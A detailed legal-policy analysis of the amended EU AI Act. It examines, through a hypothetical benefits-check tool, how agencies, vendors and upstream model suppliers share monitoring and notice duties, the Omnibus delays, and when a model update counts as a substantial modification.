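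Audits also cost the agency money. Under the clauses, it pays any outside auditor and reimburses the vendor's reasonable costs, although it owes the vendor nothing if the audit finds a breach.

### Staff and money

Monitoring by the agency takes a lot of staff time. At three hours a check, a control sample of 50 unselected files a month takes 150 hours, roughly the working time of one full-time official. If twelve agencies use the same tool, they need twelve officials for this task alone. A national agency can probably spare an official, but a town hall with a handful of benefits staff may not be able to.

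Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether agencies have the necessary skills is mostly indirect. The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, runs to 64 pages. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority reportedly released a free desktop program for deployers that rates each affected right on four risk indicators (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The authority evidently expects deployers to need help, but neither document shows how many agencies have someone who can analyse the tool's outputs.

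The legislators seem to have had similar doubts. The Omnibus relaxed the general duty on AI literacy, so deployers must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level. It also requires the AI Office to offer an automated questionnaire for the impact assessment. But it did not relax Article 26(2), so the officials who oversee the benefits tool must still have the necessary competence, even if the agency struggles to recruit them.

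Sharing the work would reduce the cost. Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely on an earlier impact assessment in similar cases, so a small town could start from a neighbour's. But if the town copies the whole document, it leaves out the local knowledge that was the reason for giving it the task. The neighbour's assessment may not mention, for example, that a charity in the town fills in forms with standard sentences.

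Equality bodies and ombuds institutions might notice a problem that the agency misses, for example if the charity's clients complain to them. But these bodies also have shortages, and The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026) reports the Commission's finding that they need reliable resources and technical expertise.

Some agencies may also prefer not to look for problems. Extra checks can recover money, so a manager judged on recovered payments may welcome 260 selected files a month. A finding that the tool has singled out disabled people since March would bring complaints and perhaps compensation claims. The agency would have to make that finding itself, because nobody else holds the figures.

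## The case for binding the supplier of the underlying model

The agency can count its selected files and the vendor can compare its customers, but only after the model has changed. The upstream supplier knows in advance when it will replace the model and how it trained the new one. It also decides whether the old model stays available, and so whether anyone can reverse the change. Yet it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the benefits tool, so most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it.

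Notice from the supplier would also take little work. Suppose 40 vendors have built high-risk tools on the same model. The supplier can tell all of them about a change in one message. Otherwise, each vendor has to send the model a set of test cases every day and look for changes in the answers. The supplier may also hear complaints from all 40, so it could learn that the new model misreads scanned forms before the benefits vendor has its first monthly figures.

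*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act divides duties between companies, builds on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Three of these favour binding the supplier: it controls the model, earns money whenever the tool processes an application, and has the expertise to compare two versions of the model. Foreseeability counts against binding the supplier, because it may not know that any benefits office depends on its model.

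The most detailed work on these duties is a pair of papers by Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg, for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. CERRE's members include regulators, universities and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the series support or input. Microsoft sells access to AI models through its cloud service, so it has a direct interest in how far suppliers' duties extend. Schnurr writes in a personal capacity, and the members are not responsible for the content. Both papers date from June 2026, before the Omnibus became law.

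Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, accepts the central point of this view, that suppliers may know of updates and emerging risks that the provider of the high-risk system does not. He therefore considers it particularly suitable for suppliers to report updates on their own initiative, since a provider cannot ask about a change it has not heard of.

### What every model supplier must document

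Article 53(1)(b) requires suppliers of general-purpose models to draw up information, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build on the model, as RGPD's *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. Article 53 already applies, whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

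The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. Where applicable, the supplier must also describe the type and origin of the training data. From this the vendor can tell whether a new model accepts a 40-page application and whether the supplier's policy allows benefits work, but not whether the model will select 10% or 13% of applicants.

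Annex XII does not mention advance notice of updates, a model's withdrawal date or test results. Test results go into a separate file under Article 53(1)(a). The supplier must give that file to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but need not give it to vendors.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) adds some detail for the companies that choose to sign it. It commits them to updating their documentation for new versions of a model and keeping the earlier documentation until ten years after the model came onto the market. They also commit to publishing contact details and answering downstream companies' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

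So the vendor can ask how the new model differs from the old one, and a description of the old one will still exist. The Code does not require the supplier to keep the old model itself, and it helps only a vendor that knows it has something to ask about. A vendor that notices the change from its monthly totals and then waits 14 days for an answer may not get one until about 44 days after the change. At 60 additional checks a month, the agency will by then have checked nearly 90 additional people without anyone knowing why.

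The national authority can also obtain information through the AI Office. The Code commits signatories to answering the Office when it asks on behalf of a national authority assessing a high-risk system built on another company's model. An authority investigating the benefits tool could therefore see documents that the vendor has never seen.

The Code's documentation commitments do not apply to free and open-source models that meet certain conditions, unless a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale. This exemption matters less for the benefits tool if the vendor downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, because the supplier cannot then suddenly replace the model.

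### The written agreement

Article 25(4) comes closest to binding the supplier to the needs of a particular high-risk system. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the system's provider and any third party that supplies part of it must make a written agreement. It must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

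The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. A model arguably counted as a component before, but suppliers can no longer dispute that models are covered. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to suppliers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable.

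In the final law, the European Parliament and Council added Article 25(2) and (4) to the obligations in Article 99(4) that carry fines. The new entry covers "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models, so it applies to the supplier of the underlying model. A firm that supplies only a dataset may not be covered. Article 25 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, which does not apply to the benefits tool until December 2027, so no authority can fine anyone over the tool under this provision before then.

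Article 25(4) requires both the vendor and the supplier to make the agreement, so a vendor that accepts the supplier's standard terms without checking whether they specify the necessary help could also be in breach.

The Act does not specify what help is necessary. Schnurr reads it as requiring the supplier to provide at least the relevant information that the provider cannot reasonably obtain itself. In his view, the two sides cannot waive this duty, but the supplier may decline requests that do not serve a specific obligation under the Act. He suggests that the more a component shapes the system's risks, the more help the provider should be able to request. On that test, the vendor of the benefits tool could ask a lot of the model's supplier, because the model reads every application and largely determines who faces a check. The vendor could ask much less of a company that supplies a postcode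 lookup.

Schnurr also proposes categories of information for suppliers to share, as a basis for discussion. For the benefits tool, the most useful would be:

- how the model's performance varies over time and between uses;
- what events might make its performance worse;
- how the supplier tested it;
- updates and security patches, as they become available;
- serious incidents in other systems that use the same model.

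The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for these agreements, and the Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25. Both could make such a list a common minimum. The legislators did not add "AI model" to the sentence on voluntary terms, which still refers only to tools, services, components and processes. The AI Office can probably treat a model as a component, but suppliers might argue otherwise.

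Trade secrets limit what the vendor can demand. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page reproduces the text on suppliers' role and the written agreement, which Schnurr cites for the rule that sharing should not compromise intellectual property. Where information is too sensitive to share with the vendor, he suggests that the supplier could give it to an authority or an independent third party to check, though he acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this. But trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold the date of an update, because the date reveals nothing about how the model works.

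### When the vendor has no contract with the model maker

Many vendors get the model through another company rather than from its maker. They rent it through a cloud platform that hosts models from many companies, or they build on a general assistant that runs on someone else's model. CERRE (2025) describes such cloud platforms as influential intermediaries that the Act barely addresses, although they could be crucial for sharing information about risks.

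Article 25(4) refers only to agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. Read literally, it would require the benefits vendor to make a separate agreement with every company in the chain, including some it cannot identify. Schnurr recommends that information be passed along through the existing contracts instead. The vendor would make its agreement with the platform, and the platform would obtain the information it needs from the model maker.

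Schnurr would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system. This is more practical, but it could leave the company that changes the model without any duty, because the vendor's contract would be with the platform and not the model maker. If the model maker has not promised the platform any notice, the platform has nothing to pass on. Schnurr accepts that the Act largely does not address contracts further up the chain and asks for guidance on them. That guidance would at least have to require each company to obtain from its own supplier the notice it owes its customers.

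### A general assistant turned into a benefits tool

Article 25(2) covers the case where the vendor starts with a finished general-purpose assistant instead of a bare model and changes its purpose, so that it now selects benefit applications for checks. The vendor becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's original provider must cooperate closely with the vendor. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that connects to an assistant over the internet, sends it a job description with a batch of CVs, and receives a ranked shortlist.

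The original Act left the content of this cooperation vague. The Omnibus now lists three things that it must include where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If the assistant's provider knew that a new version tends to treat standard sentences as copied text, it would have to tell the vendor about this failure mode. The vendor could then test the tool on forms from the charity that helps disabled people before the agency selected any of those forms. Article 25(2) does not specify whether this cooperation continues after each update. It probably should, because the provider obligations it supports last for the life of the system.

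Under Article 25(2), the assistant's provider can avoid all of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough. Schnurr wants guidance on the form of such a statement and on whether the provider must also take technical measures to enforce it. Under Recital 85, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation", so the recital does not override the exemption.

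In June 2026, Schnurr considered it unclear whether a supplier of a bare model could rely on the same exemption to avoid the written agreement under Article 25(4). In the companion paper, Schnurr proposes that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use, except where a supplier knew of the use and accepted it, for example by marketing its model for such uses. The final text makes it harder to argue that the exemption covers the written agreement. When legislators rewrote both provisions in July, they kept the exemption in Article 25(2), where it begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and added nothing similar to Article 25(4).

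A supplier can still refuse to sell to the vendor, or end the contract if the vendor breaks the supplier's terms of use. If every large supplier did so, vendors of public-sector tools would have to use open models or do without.

### Notice, old versions and frozen versions

None of these provisions expressly requires the supplier to announce a new model in advance, keep the old one running for a time, or let the vendor stay on a fixed version (version pinning).

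| What the vendor needs | Article 53 and Annex XII | Code of Practice (signatories only) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the model changes | No express duty | No express duty | If the agreement specifies it |
| A description of the new model | Yes | Yes, with answers to further questions normally within 14 days | If the agreement specifies more |
| Access for testing before the switch | No express duty | No express duty | If the agreement specifies it |
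| Continued access to the old model | No express duty | Old documentation only | If the agreement specifies it |
| A fixed version | No express duty | No express duty | If the agreement specifies it |

The vendor still has a good argument that the agreement must include advance notice of changes to the model. Article 15 requires the benefits tool to perform consistently throughout its life, and Article 72 requires the vendor to check that it does. The vendor's tests can detect a change only after it has happened, so the vendor must rely on the supplier for advance notice. On Schnurr's reading, a supplier must provide at least the information that the vendor cannot obtain itself.

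The argument for keeping the old model available is weaker but still reasonable. A vendor that has stored the old model's answers can compare them with the new model's answers on the same cases. But it needs the old model itself to run new applications through both versions, or to switch back if the new model is worse.

The notice needed depends mainly on how long it takes people to check the differences between the two models' results. Suppose the vendor runs 1,000 stored applications through both models. The old model selects 100, and the new one selects 80 of those plus 50 others. Staff already know the outcome for the first 100, but someone has to examine the 50 new ones, which is about a month's work for one person. The vendor then needs time to adjust its instructions to the model and repeat the test, and the agency has to prepare its staff. Two weeks' notice would be too short, but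 two months would be reasonable.

Version pinning would avoid the rush, provided the version label covers everything that affects the output. Schnurr lists new input and output filters and changes to the model itself as separate changes that can alter a system's risks. If the supplier's terms fix the model but let it change the filters, the share of selected applicants could still jump while the version number stays the same.

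Suppliers' testing practices can cause the same problem. Schnurr describes how companies compare a new version with the current one by sending randomly chosen users to the new one, sometimes with their consent. In the benefits tool, such a test could expose two similar applicants to different models on the same morning, one of which the vendor had never assessed. The vendor's contract should keep its applications out of these tests. Private previews, in which selected business customers try a new model before its release, would be much more useful because the vendor could run its comparison while the agency continued to use the old model.

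A permanent right to the old model would go too far. Old models may have security weaknesses that are fixed in newer ones, and Article 15 requires cybersecurity as well as consistent accuracy. The supplier would also have to reserve computing capacity for models that few customers still use. Running both versions for some months would give the vendor most of the benefit at a much lower cost. Vendors comparing suppliers' published terms should therefore check whether each supplier offers a fixed version, how long the old and new versions overlap, and how much notice the supplier gives before withdrawal.

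### Can a general supplier answer for every use?

Suppliers reply that they cannot test a general-purpose model for every use their customers make of it. The company behind the model in the benefits tool may also serve translators, programmers and advertising agencies. It has no benefit applications to test with and doesn't know the eligibility rules. Schnurr notes that even a supplier with few customers may have little insight into how they use its system.

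Its own tests could also give the wrong answer. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates surgical risk and others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. When the first system's maker updates it, its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But the other vendors adjusted their systems to the old estimates, so those systems may now perform worse even though nobody has changed them. Similarly, a new language model could become better at spotting copied text in general and still treat the charity's clients unfairly.

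Broad duties would also affect companies that have nothing to do with high-risk AI. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that consults an online service. The company behind the service does not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and nobody has a realistic opportunity to sign an agreement. He warns that high-risk duties could turn into general requirements for digital services and that suppliers could face a flood of speculative requests. He also warns that some suppliers might stop serving high-risk uses such as medical treatment, though he does not estimate how many.

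These are good reasons not to make the supplier test benefit decisions, but they do little to justify updating the model without notice. The supplier can announce a new model without knowing what anyone uses it for, by publishing the date and writing to its business customers. Schnurr counts the need to maintain contact with all downstream providers of high-risk systems as a burden of unrequested notices, but a supplier that invoices its customers already has their addresses.

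Not every vendor can obtain notice by negotiation, either. Schnurr accepts that unequal power and information may prevent contracts from solving the problem, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when a serious incident makes it most important. A small vendor of benefits software has little influence over a supplier with thousands of customers. A short rule requiring all suppliers of general-purpose models to provide notice and a period of overlap would help such a vendor more than a broad right to negotiate "necessary" assistance. The rule would cover suppliers outside high-risk fields, but it would require very little of them.

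Someone would still have to check that suppliers comply. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November 2026 in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties on AI companies rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The letter is about large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, but a vendor that relies on a supplier's version labels is also depending on the supplier's word. The same newsletter reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. While such inquiries are under way, the AI Office is unlikely to prioritise an unannounced update that sends 60 more people a month for benefit checks.

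Even a conscientious supplier depends on the vendor and the agency to report a problem such as the one with the charity's forms. The supplier can then correct the model or warn its other customers.

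## The case for lighter and later duties

People who want lighter and later duties argue that vendors, agencies and model suppliers could not have done the extra work properly in 2026, because the standards, guidance and supervisors were not ready. This view largely prevailed in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and which became law eight months later.

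### What was missing in 2026

The Act sets general requirements and leaves the detail to European standards. Without a standard, a vendor has to guess what a supervisor will accept, build its procedures on that guess and perhaps rebuild them later. Under the original timetable, the vendor of a benefits tool would have needed a working quality management system ten weeks before it could rely on EN 18286, the standard for such systems.

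The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also lists delays in naming national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of guidance. It warns that these delays could raise costs for public authorities as well as businesses. For example, an agency can't notify the national authority of its fundamental rights impact assessment if its country has not yet appointed one. The European Parliament and Council accept this argument in recital 40, concluding that the likely rise in costs did not justify keeping the original date.

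Supporters of the delay had different aims, and a government could support later duties without wanting lighter ones. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE wanted time for a wider revision. Its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argues that, without the time pressure, legislators could assess whether the Act works in practice and where it needs improvement. Denmark wanted a targeted extension to remain the main purpose of the Omnibus, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects comments from 21 governments.

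The Commission received 718 responses to its first consultations in 2025, 513 to a later call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small companies. It reports broad support for making some digital rules simpler to apply. But the consultations also covered cybersecurity and data law, so these totals don't show how many respondents wanted to postpone the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), stakeholders repeatedly said that simplification was often less about changing the rules than about explaining how they apply, which supports prompt guidance more than a long delay.

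### From a moving date to a fixed one

Some business groups had asked for a 24-month pause. In September 2025 the press reported that the Commission had ruled out any pause, according to *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) by Liberties, a network of civil-liberties organisations. Liberties urged the Commission to keep to that position, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

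The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have tied the starting date to the readiness of standards and other support. The rules for Annex III systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, and those for Annex I systems twelve months after. If the Commission had not confirmed this in time, the rules would have started on the dates that are now in the Act.

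An advantage of this approach was that the duties could have applied sooner. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was ready, the vendor of the benefits tool would have had to comply from 1 September, three months earlier than it does now. However, neither the vendor nor the agency could have planned for that date until March, and six months is short for a public body that has to find money in its annual budget and renegotiate a contract. The Commission also writes much of the guidance, so it could have postponed the law by finishing that work late.

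Critics on both sides of the debate objected to the moving date. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions, questioned it in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) because it might undermine legal certainty. Ireland, which supported an extension, called fixed dates essential for the same reason. By February 2026 the Council's draft contained fixed dates, which Denmark welcomed.

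The legislators made the Commission's latest possible dates the only ones, which gave companies certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed. The duties will not start before December 2027 even if every standard is ready that spring, and if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them. In recital 40 the legislators call on the Commission to have the support in place in time, but the starting date does not depend on it.

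The decision came very late. Finland had asked that companies and the public sector receive notice well before August 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Until that summer, agencies had to either spend money preparing for August or count on a postponement. Liberties had warned that a delay would penalise providers committed to protecting fundamental rights, and vendors that prepared on time did pay for compliance sooner than competitors that waited.

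### What happened to the monitoring template

The 2024 version of Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan, with a list of its elements, by 2 February 2026. Eleven weeks before that deadline, the Commission proposed dropping the requirement. The amended paragraph instead requires guidance, "including a template", by 2 September 2027. The word "voluntary" appears only in recital 41, but the legislators also removed the Commission's power to make the template binding. A vendor may therefore use another format if its plan meets the Act's requirements.

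In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council state as a general principle that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. They add that flexibility lets providers design monitoring that suits their own organisation. They also accept that providers need to know how to comply, so they kept a duty to publish guidance. They give no figures or examples of the harm a binding template would have done.

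The maker of an insulin pump can check blood sugar readings within minutes, while the vendor of the benefits tool may wait months to learn which selected files contained errors. If both had to use the same detailed form, each would find fields that make no sense for its product. A small vendor might also fill in the form without thinking about the risks of its own product.

A short list of compulsory elements would have avoided most of this. Every provider can state what might go wrong, how it would notice, what result would trigger action and who would act. The list could also have required any provider that builds on another company's model to record the model's version. Authorities, and agencies that obtained the plans by contract, could then have compared them more easily. The voluntary template can still include a line for the model's version, and many vendors will probably follow the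 template, since a supervisor is less likely to question the official format. How much the change matters will depend on how specific the Commission makes its template.

The new timetable is harder to defend. The amended Act leaves three months between the template and the main starting date, down from six in the original. Denmark had asked for guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they apply, which would have meant early June 2027. Three months is enough to fill in a form, but it may be too little if the template suggests an indicator for which the vendor needs new data from the agency, because the two may first have to change their contract. The vendor can start with EN 18286 and the Spanish guide, but the lack of timely support was the justification for the delay.

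### One incident, several reports

Businesses also complained that they have to report the same event to several authorities. The Commission's working document cites a study in which 82% of the organisations surveyed had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident. Completing another form does not stop an attack and occupies staff who could be repairing the damage.

The Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports in a separate bill, the broader Digital Omnibus. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it and pass each report to the right authorities. It would cover data breaches and several kinds of security incident, but not serious incidents under the AI Act. The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence of the cost of Article 73.

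The benefits tool may also involve less duplicate reporting than the complaint suggests. If the new model showed one applicant's medical records to another, the agency, which is responsible for the data, would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The vendor, as the provider, would file any report under Article 73. Because the agency and the vendor would file separately, a shared form would save them less work than it saves a bank that files every report itself.

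Liberties opposed an industry proposal to streamline Article 73 reports together with data-breach notices. It argued that Article 73 gives supervisors early warning of dangerous systems, and that providers should inform every relevant authority directly instead of relying on authorities to inform each other. A single entry point could meet most of this objection, because every authority would still receive the report and the duty to report would stay the same. The adopted Omnibus did not merge the two. Its main change to incident reporting was that providers of systems supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to that office.

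### How much money does it save?

The Commission estimated that its November 2025 proposal would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. It called these estimates initial, and its explanatory memorandum doesn't specify over what period the savings arise or how much comes from the delay. The Commission also made the estimates before the legislators changed the proposal considerably.

The Commission wanted to abolish registration for systems in the Annex III areas that their providers consider not to be high-risk. It assumed that at most 1,485 companies would each save €100, for a total of €148,500 a year. The EDPB and EDPS called these savings negligible and said that abolishing registration would encourage providers to claim too readily that their systems are not high-risk. The legislators kept the registration duty and shortened the form.

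The proposal would also have cost money. The Commission expected to need 53 full-time staff for the AI Office's new tasks, 15 of whom it could transfer from other work, but it expected member states to save money on supervision.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no meaningful policy options to compare. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected this reasoning and described the changes as comprehensive and far-reaching. AK Europa has a point, at least on the dates, because the Commission could have compared its moving date with a fixed one, or a delay of six months with one of 16. Estonia, commenting on the Council's draft, asked the drafters to specify the "challenges" that made the amendments necessary.

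The Commission also argued that the proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it altered neither the scope of the regulated systems nor the substantive requirements. But the proposal delayed when people would benefit from those requirements. If a badly monitored tool singles out an applicant earlier in 2027, a duty that starts in December will not protect that person, although data protection and equality law already apply. A full comparison would weigh the savings against such cases.

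A delay also does not reduce the ongoing work of monitoring. The monthly check of unselected files takes just as long whether the agency starts in 2026 or 2027. A town hall that cannot spare the staff needs money, shared officials or a less time-consuming method.

### How 16 months can become three and a half years

The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective. But they were concerned that AI was developing quickly while people waited for protection, and that more systems would fall under the Act's exemption for existing systems, which they had objected to since 2021.

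The 16-month postponement can delay compliance by much longer for public bodies. Under the original dates, a benefits tool first sold in January 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Now its vendor and the agency using it have until August 2030, more than three and a half years later, unless the tool's design changes significantly.

The two bodies also invited the legislators to keep the original date for some obligations, such as those on transparency, but the legislators postponed all the high-risk duties in Chapter III together. Keeping the date for some duties would have been a reasonable compromise, because an agency doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that an AI tool assesses their claims. Agencies do first need to know which tools are high-risk, and the guidelines on that question are still a draft. That justifies a delay for borderline cases, but a tool that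 selects benefit claims for checks is hardly one of them.

### Postponed, loosened and tightened

*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament's internal market committee, distinguishes administrative simplification from more substantive changes to safeguards. The adopted text contains both, and some stricter rules.

| | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed | Core rules for high-risk systems | 16 months for Annex III, 12 for Annex I |
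| Postponed | National sandboxes for supervised testing | Due by August 2027 instead of August 2026 |
| Loosened | Monitoring template | Voluntary instead of binding |
| Loosened | Quality management | Simplified version open to most small and medium-sized companies, not only the very smallest |
| Loosened | Technical documentation | Simplified form also open to somewhat larger companies, the "small mid-caps" |
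| Loosened | Registration of systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Shorter entry |
| Tightened | Suppliers' cooperation with providers | More specific duties, backed by fines |
| Tightened | AI-generated sexual images | New bans on non-consensual images of real people and on child abuse material |
| Tightened | AI Office | Detailed powers to inspect and fine the companies it supervises |

The simplified quality management rules matter most for monitoring because monitoring is part of the quality management system. The EDPB and EDPS objected to easing product-safety duties according to company size, since a small company can sell an AI system that causes great harm. In the benefits example, a vendor with 30 employees could supply all twelve agencies with a system that assesses 24,000 applications a month.

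Supporters can point to Article 17(2), which requires even small providers to keep the rigour needed for their systems to comply. The Commission must also write guidelines on which parts of quality management small companies may simplify, without lowering the level of protection. For instance, it could let the vendor combine several written procedures into one document but still expect the vendor to check the model's version every day.

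## Does a model update make a new system?

Suppose the vendor's daily check shows that the benefits tool has started running on a new model. If this change is a *substantial modification*, the Act treats the changed tool as a new system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment even if the agency keeps using the tool as before. Otherwise, the first assessment remains valid and the vendor continues its monitoring. The Omnibus did not change this rule or the definition of a substantial modification.

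### The tests in the definition

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- it happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service;
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment;
- it either affects the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

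The timing is usually clear, except when a vendor tests a new version on live cases. Schnurr notes that running a new model on a random tenth of applications could count either as research or as use of a modified system. It should count as use, because the people the new model selects face real checks.

The Act does not specify when a change "affects" compliance. On a narrow reading, a change does so only if the system then fails a requirement. But Article 20 already obliges the provider to correct or withdraw a system that fails, so the definition would add little. On a broad reading, a change affects compliance as soon as the old evidence no longer proves it. Almost every new model would then count, because the accuracy figures in the instructions for use come from the vendor's tests of the old model. Schnurr proposes an intermediate test, under which a change counts if it significantly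 affects performance or qualities such as bias and robustness, or adds functions that bring new or greater risks. In practice, the vendor would repeat its tests. If the results hold, compliance is unaffected. Otherwise, or if the vendor cannot tell, it should treat the change as substantial.

An improvement probably does not count as a substantial modification. The concept comes from general EU product law, which the Commission explains in its 2022 "Blue Guide". According to Schnurr, the guide's test is whether a change that the first risk assessment did not foresee alters the product's performance, purpose or type, and whether it brings a different hazard or a higher risk. A model that finds more errors and treats nobody worse does neither. Under the guide, which is not binding, a manufacturer that needs a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.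 The vendor of the benefits tool would have to test accuracy and bias again, but not whether the tool still writes its logs correctly.

### What counts as planned

Some systems keep learning after release. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A tool that adjusts itself every week to officials' corrections could fall under this rule, as long as it stays within the limits the provider assessed.

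The rule probably does not cover a supplier that replaces a model. Recital 128 describes learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, and the benefits tool does not do this when another company swaps one finished model for another. The vendor hardly needs the special rule, though, because the general definition already excludes changes that the provider planned, for any kind of system.

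It is harder to determine how precise the plan must be. A vendor could write that "the supplier may release new versions" and claim to have foreseen every update. Any company that rents a model can foresee that much, so the definition would no longer cover any update. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, since this determines who has to reassess what later.

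A plan should therefore count only if the provider has assessed its consequences. Before a new model exists, the provider can state which supplier's models it will accept, which tests a new one must pass, what results it must reach and what happens if it fails.

### Four changes to a recruitment tool

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance and performance data, and add a function that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the first assessment. He leaves largely open whether four smaller changes would also count.

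The retailer starts using the unchanged tool for all its vacancies, including those for accountants. This is probably a new purpose, because the definition refers to the purpose that the provider assessed, and the vendor assessed a skills profile for shop staff. One could argue that the purpose has only grown, since recruitment is still the same item in Annex III.

The retailer periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned the retraining and set a limit for such shifts, only a shift beyond that limit can affect compliance. Without a plan, a small shift still does not affect compliance if the earlier test results hold. But retraining could affect compliance if the tool then rejected far more older applicants.

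The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. The vendor foresaw that customers would use these settings. But if they run from 0 to 100 and the vendor tested the tool only at 50, it did not assess what happens at 90. The instructions should state the range that the vendor tested, and the software should preferably block settings outside it.

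If a vendor replaces the general-purpose model underlying a tool and the tool's accuracy falls significantly, the vendor can hardly deny that the change affects compliance. Whether the update makes a new system then depends on whether the first assessment covered the replacement.

### When one update disturbs the next system

The definition works worst for systems that use each other's results, such as those in Schnurr's hospital. Suppose an update to the system that estimates surgical risk reduces the number of elderly patients it rates as high-risk from 300 in 1,000 to 200. The ward alarm system sets tighter limits for high-risk patients, so 100 patients now get looser limits, which the alarm system's maker chose to suit the old ratings. The alarms also feed a fourth system, which helps allocate beds.

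The maker of the risk system had planned the update, so the update was not a substantial modification. The other three systems did not change. Nobody has to carry out a new assessment, although patients may be in more danger than before.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat several linked systems as one if their joint results materially influence an individual decision. This rule only determines whether a system is high-risk, but applying it to modifications as well might solve the problem. The hospital's update would then be a change to the combined system, which would need a provider. The hospital is the obvious candidate because it linked the parts, but it is probably less able to assess them than any of the four vendors.

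An easier remedy would be for each vendor to state the range of inputs it has tested and for the hospital to tell the other vendors about every update. The benefits agency could do the same for the tool that turns scanned letters into text.

### The benefits tool with a plan and without one

The new model does not alter the purpose of the benefits tool, so only its effect on compliance matters.

Suppose first that the vendor planned for new models, and its assessment allows a newer version from the same supplier if that version passes a replay test on 1,000 stored applications. To pass, the tool must select between 8% and 14% of the applications, at least 25% of those selected must contain an error, and the gap between groups of applicants must not widen by more than 3 percentage points. The new model selects 130 applications (13%), of which 36 (28%) contain an error, and the gap widens by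 2 percentage points. The model passes, so the update is not a substantial modification, even though the tool now sends 60 more people a month for checks.

If the plan had set the upper limit at 12%, the result would have fallen outside it, and the vendor would have had to treat the update as unplanned. Vendors therefore have a reason to choose wide limits, and no outside body reads the plan for a benefits tool before release. But a limit of 40% would allow 800 checks a month, which at three hours each is four times the agency's original workload. A vendor that chose this limit should be able to show that officials could still oversee the tool properly.

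The plan also requires the vendor to test a new model before switching to it. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the vendor has not followed the plan, even if the results are good. The vendor can avoid this only if the supplier gives advance notice or keeps the model version fixed, and the Act does not expressly guarantee either.

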